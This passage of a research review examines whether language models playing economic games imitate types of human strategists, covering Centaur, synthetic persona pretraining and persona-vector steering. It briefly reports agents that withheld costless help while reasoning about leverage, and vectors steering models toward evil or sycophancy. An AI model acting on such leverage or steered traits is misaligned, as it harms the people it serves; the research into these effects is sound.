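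In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt stated how similar the opponent was to the model. Six of nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent, and more reasoning effort brought play closer to a formal model of similarity-based cooperation. A textbook game theorist would defect at every level of similarity. An evidential decision theorist would cooperate with a near copy, but a model could have learned that argument from philosophers' writing.

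Other results don't fit a selfish, calculating player. o1 defected in 84 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, but it gave nothing in only 16 percent of dictator games, where keeping everything earns the most. Its play looks more like that of a fair-minded person who expects others to defect. o1 became more cooperative in repeated games with GPT-4o as its partner. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet in all 100 runs of another game it gave up 6 points to punish someone who had wronged a stranger. A model imitating a selfish player would have kept those points.

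Models also bargain when there is nothing to gain from it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that could fulfil one another's requests without losing anything. Some withheld their help and wrote about leverage and conditional sharing in their reasoning. Correct calculation would have led them to help, so their behavior is easier to explain as imitation of a trader, although written reasoning may rationalize a choice that it didn't cause.

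Removing the reasoning doesn't reliably restore steady cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had models play social dilemmas without writing any reasoning and varied how many past rounds they could see. In one dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in nearly every round, however many past rounds it saw. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99 percent with one past round to 25 percent with 80. Across the models, the declines without reasoning varied greatly from run to run and did not look like systematic retaliation.

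A more direct test would present the same correct analysis of a new game's payoffs in two styles, an economist's and a food bank volunteer's, and ask a base model and a reasoning model to continue each text with a move. If a model's move depends on the style, it is imitating the type of player the style suggests. If it chooses the move with the highest payoff in both cases, it is calculating. Comparing the models would show whether training for reasoning changes which of these a model does.

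## Changing the training text or the internal activations

A base model and its post-trained version differ in many ways, so comparing their play can't show which difference matters. Researchers can learn more about causes by changing one thing, either the training text or the model's internal activations during play. If a model imitates a mixture of strategists, training it on more text by one type of player should make it play like that type more often.

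### Training on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) converted the records of 160 psychological experiments into plain text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and each transcript covers one person's complete session. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts and named the result Centaur. Training penalized errors only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice, so this was behavioral cloning of known subjects. Llama's own parameters stayed fixed while training adjusted added parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

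The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table converts the average penalties into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the person's choice. The cognitive models are psychologists' models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
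| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | – |

The gain came from training on human choices, not from extra training in general. An earlier version of the article, *Centaur* (2024), includes three other Llama models that developers had trained further for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning. None predicted the participants' choices better than the base model.

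Centaur also had an advantage over the cognitive models because it saw all of a participant's earlier choices, while each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants. In two experiments, when the researchers removed the earlier choices, Centaur did no better than the cognitive models. *Centaur* argues that the model must infer who produced a record of choices to predict how it continues, which is the role of the posterior over types in the mixture formula. But a model could also benefit from the record just by learning that people tend to repeat their earlier choices.

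Some of the sessions that Centaur generated on its own look more like a mixture of strategies. In the two-step task, some people repeat the choice that was last rewarded, while others plan ahead using what they know about where each choice leads. Centaur's sessions included both kinds of player and blends of the two, and their distribution had two peaks, as it does among people.

### Centaur and strategic games

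Psych-101 mostly covers learning and individual decisions, and Binz and colleagues plan to add economic games in a later version. But they did test Centaur on human data from Akata and colleagues' repeated games, and report that it predicted people's choices well. In another test, which used four economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 percent accuracy but artificial players' moves with only 35 percent. Human subjects had shown the same difference. This second test did not measure how Centaur itself plays.

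Centaur did not reproduce the students' choices in Gao and colleagues' 11–20 game, although GPT-4o did after training on them. This is compatible with Centaur's success in the repeated games, because its input there included a person's earlier moves, while in the 11–20 game it was given only the rules.

A stronger test of the mixture view would be to train two copies of one base model, one on guesses by undergraduates and the other on guesses by game theorists, and then have both play a new game. If each copy had learned a type of strategist and not just a list of numbers, the copy trained on theorists' guesses should also play this game closer to equilibrium than the other.

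### Predicting a player and playing alone

A model can predict people well and still play differently from them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A rule that usually repeats the last choice predicts a sensible player fairly well, since such a player rarely switches. But when the rule plays by itself, it doesn't respond to the swap.

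Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than an instruction-tuned Llama did, but adapted less to the swap when it played alone. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. In a second task, people explore more with six choices left than with one, but Centaur did not when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people in this task, but they measured different statistics. In a card-sorting task outside Psych-101, Centaur made many more errors than people.

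None of these tasks involves an opponent, but the base models that predicted people best in Shapira and colleagues' experiments might have the same weakness when they play a repeated game themselves.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur relies on the task description, using four tasks in which it predicted people especially well. In all four, Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did when the instructions were removed, and also when it was given a false instruction to always answer J. Given only the earlier choices, it beat the cognitive models in two of the tasks. It did best with the original text.

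Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits superficial patterns and doesn't really understand instructions. The result with the false instruction is weaker evidence for this than Centaur's success when given only the choices. The transcript with the false instruction showed a person who often pressed other keys, so a good predictor should infer that the person was not following the instruction. The success with choices alone is harder to dismiss, because a record of key presses doesn't include the payoffs. For a game, an experimenter could test this by keeping the record of moves and changing the payoffs in the instructions. If the predictions stayed the same, the model would be continuing a habit rather than imitating a strategist.

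Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behavior without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that general language models given only information about the structure of the two-step task fit human choices nearly as well as Centaur did. These objections matter less here, because a model can imitate a player's moves without thinking as the player does. But critics cited by Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can, which is a failure to imitate people.

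*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic. It claims that data generated by models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human data, and that such models can simulate a described participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. However, Psych-101 as published contains little information about individual participants, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it is strongly biased towards people from rich Western countries. A model trained on it therefore has little data from which to learn how a described person's choices differ from other people's.

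### Adding a character during pretraining

Centaur's training began after Llama had learned from a vast amount of other text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added a new character during pretraining. They had another language model write comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, guided by a list of values called a constitution. The comments made up about half a percent of the training text.

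The main experiment trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. One model's training text included the comments from the start, another's included them only in the final stage of pretraining, and a third's included them in both periods. The fourth and fifth models had no comments, and the fifth also did not learn from harmful documents. All five then received the same post-training, in which the assistant spoke in the new character's voice.

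The model that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution better than the models without comments. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments and 19 points less often than the model that saw them only at the end. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values. The models without early comments, including the one that had not learned from harmful documents, favored learning and creativity.

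The two models in the last comparison learned from the same documents and comments in different orders, and the order made a large difference. Under the mixture view it shouldn't, because a perfect clone's probabilities depend only on the proportions of different texts in the corpus. Even a complete count of the game-related text in a corpus might therefore not be enough to predict which players a model will imitate.

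The grammatical person of the comments also mattered. In smaller models, third-person comments hardly improved adherence to the constitution. If this also applies to games, reports that some players are generous might affect a model's own play less than an equal number of explanations by generous players of their own moves.

The assistant also had to adopt the new character. The comments reduced risky choices only if the post-training dialogues matched that character's voice. In one check, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained with early comments still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while the model trained without comments never cited them. The assistant was therefore using something it had learned in pretraining.

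The researchers measured alignment by testing the models' knowledge of the constitution, their choices in dilemmas, and their resistance to prompts designed to produce harmful answers. None of these tests was a game. The dilemmas had no opponent who responded, and the models' choices in them don't show how much money they would share. The researchers have released their models, so others could test them with a dictator game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

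### Stories about AI characters

Stories about AI could affect how a chatbot plays games in a similar way. Post-training teaches a chatbot to describe itself as an AI, and many of the AI characters in its training text are fictional. Minder and colleagues briefly summarize work by Tice and colleagues (2026) on how stories about misaligned AI in pretraining text shape a model's behavior, but the summary doesn't cover games.

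For games, an experimenter could train two assistants on copies of the same corpus, one with added stories in which AI characters betray their partners, and the other with the same stories but human characters. If the first assistant defected more often, it would have learned something about how AIs play. If both defected equally often, they might only have learned that betrayal is common.

### Computing and adding a persona vector

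Researchers can also change a model's play without changing its training. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used persona vectors to do this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. A persona vector is a list of numbers that represents a trait, such as altruism, as a direction in the model's activations. The method resembles the one Karvonen used to make a chess model play better or worse.

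Sun and Zhang started with 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how altruistic each answer was from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the supposedly altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. For each answer, they recorded the activations at layer 20 of the network's 28 layers and averaged them over the answer's tokens. If Pᵢ and Nᵢ are these averages for the altruistic and self-interested answers in pair i, and n is the number of pairs, the persona vector is

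x = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

While the model plays a game, the researchers keep the prompt the same but replace each activation a at that layer with a + βx. A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative β pushes it away. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for altruistic answers and (1, 2) for self-interested ones. The vector x would be (2, −1), and β = 3 would add 6 to the first number and subtract 3 from the second.

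### Generosity and forgiveness

Without the added vector, Qwen gave an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. With the vector at β = 3, it gave as much as $55. It also offered more in the ultimatum game and in a game where it could compensate a player it had harmed, and it cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. The rules and the prompt did not change, so the vector must have caused these differences.

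Pushing the model away from altruism had much weaker effects. Its choices became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Without any instruction, the model's answers already resembled those it gave when told to be selfish, so it may have had little room to become more selfish. Sun and Zhang also suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the opposite of altruism.

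Giving also rose at strongly negative values, which should have lowered it, so some of the rise to $55 may come from disturbing the network and not from altruism. At extreme values, the model's answers became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Adding random vectors of the same length would measure how much disturbance alone changes giving.

The model's language changed along with its choices. When pushed away from altruism in the dictator game (β = −3), the model sounded more like an economist, using the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer compared with 0.2 times without a push, but it gave hardly any less.

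The model's words and moves differed more clearly with forgiveness. Sun and Zhang computed a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in situations where another player had behaved badly. Pushing towards forgiveness raised the ratings of the model's answers in every game. But its moves became less forgiving in the trust games, in a game with costly punishment and in a game about choosing a partner. In the trust games, for instance, it talked about rebuilding confidence but recommended sending a cautious amount, around $30.

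(A small transfer isn't necessarily unforgiving, since a person can forgive a partner and still hesitate to trust them with money.)

The researchers computed the vector from answers to moral dilemmas, which may explain this gap. Those answers capture how people talk about forgiveness rather than how forgiving players move. An experimenter could instead build a vector for a strategist type from game records, by averaging the activations over games by tit-for-tat players and subtracting the average over games by players who always defect.

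### Expectations of other players

A player may make a generous move because they are generous or because they expect others to be. Sun and Zhang therefore computed separate vectors for expectations about other players. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict, for example, how much the other player would give it. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for altruism and forgiveness in the model's own behavior did.

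The researchers conclude that the model represents its own behavior partly separately from other players' behavior. This separation would help distinguish a change of strategist type from a change of belief, which is difficult with prompts alone. However, the expectation vectors came from texts about how other people will behave, so they may have worked better on predictions simply because those texts resembled the prediction task.

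The dictator and trust games offer a better test of whether the expectation vector changes only beliefs. Expectations about the other player should affect how much a person sends in the trust game, where the other player decides how much to return, but should matter much less in the dictator game, where the other player does nothing. If the vector raised giving equally in both games, it would be changing something besides beliefs.

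### When traits appear in training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such directions in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published many versions saved during pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), impoliteness and humor. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

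Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. The directions may have existed even earlier, but the model's writing was then too incoherent for the method to work. Steering toward evil reached its full effect very early in pretraining, while steering toward humor barely worked even at the end.

Vectors from these early versions also changed the behavior of the finished, post-trained model, but generally less than later vectors did. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

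Post-training weakened the vectors' effects but didn't remove them. For evil and sycophancy, the drop came mainly during preference training, as we would expect if preference training gives less weight to characters that raters dislike but doesn't erase them. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its earlier evil vectors had almost no effect after post-training.

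A vector for evil from narrated stories also made characters in dialogues more evil. A vector from dialogues had a smaller effect on narrated characters, and that effect could have been due to chance. This is some evidence that a model can carry a trait from fiction into other text. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not study generosity, retaliation or depth of reasoning, and their experiments included no games. Their results make it plausible that the altruism direction in Qwen also dates from pretraining, but they don't show it.

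### From a trait to a type of strategist

The game results come from one small model. Sun and Zhang call it a base model, which could mean a model without post-training or just the model they built on. They used GPT-4.1 mini both to select the answers for the vectors and to rate the results, so any error in how it judges forgiveness could affect both steps. The dollar amounts are more trustworthy than the ratings, because GPT-4.1 mini only had to find a number in the answer.

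Even a perfectly reliable altruism vector would not prove that the model contains several strategists, because a single player with adjustable generosity would respond in the same way. The average gift of $55 could also come from a mix of very small and very large gifts, which would look more like a change in the weights of a mixture of strategists. Researchers should therefore publish the distribution of gifts as well as the average.

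A strategist type also specifies how a player responds to what others do. Changing a player that always defects into a tit-for-tat player should raise cooperation after the opponent cooperates and leave it low after the opponent defects. A vector that raises cooperation equally in both cases makes the player more cooperative but doesn't make it play tit-for-tat. Sun and Zhang's games can't distinguish these two changes well, because the model makes only one decision in each game, even when the prompt describes earlier rounds.

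Steering also doesn't show that a model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes. Sun and Zhang found that instructions to be altruistic move the activations along the altruism vector, but these instructions leave the model little to infer. A more informative test would show the model a player's cooperative record in the prisoner's dilemma before that player divides money. If the record moved the activations along the vector and increased the amount given, an experimenter could repeat the game with that movement removed. A smaller amount would then suggest that the model had inferred from the record that the player was generous, and had used this direction to decide how much the player would give.
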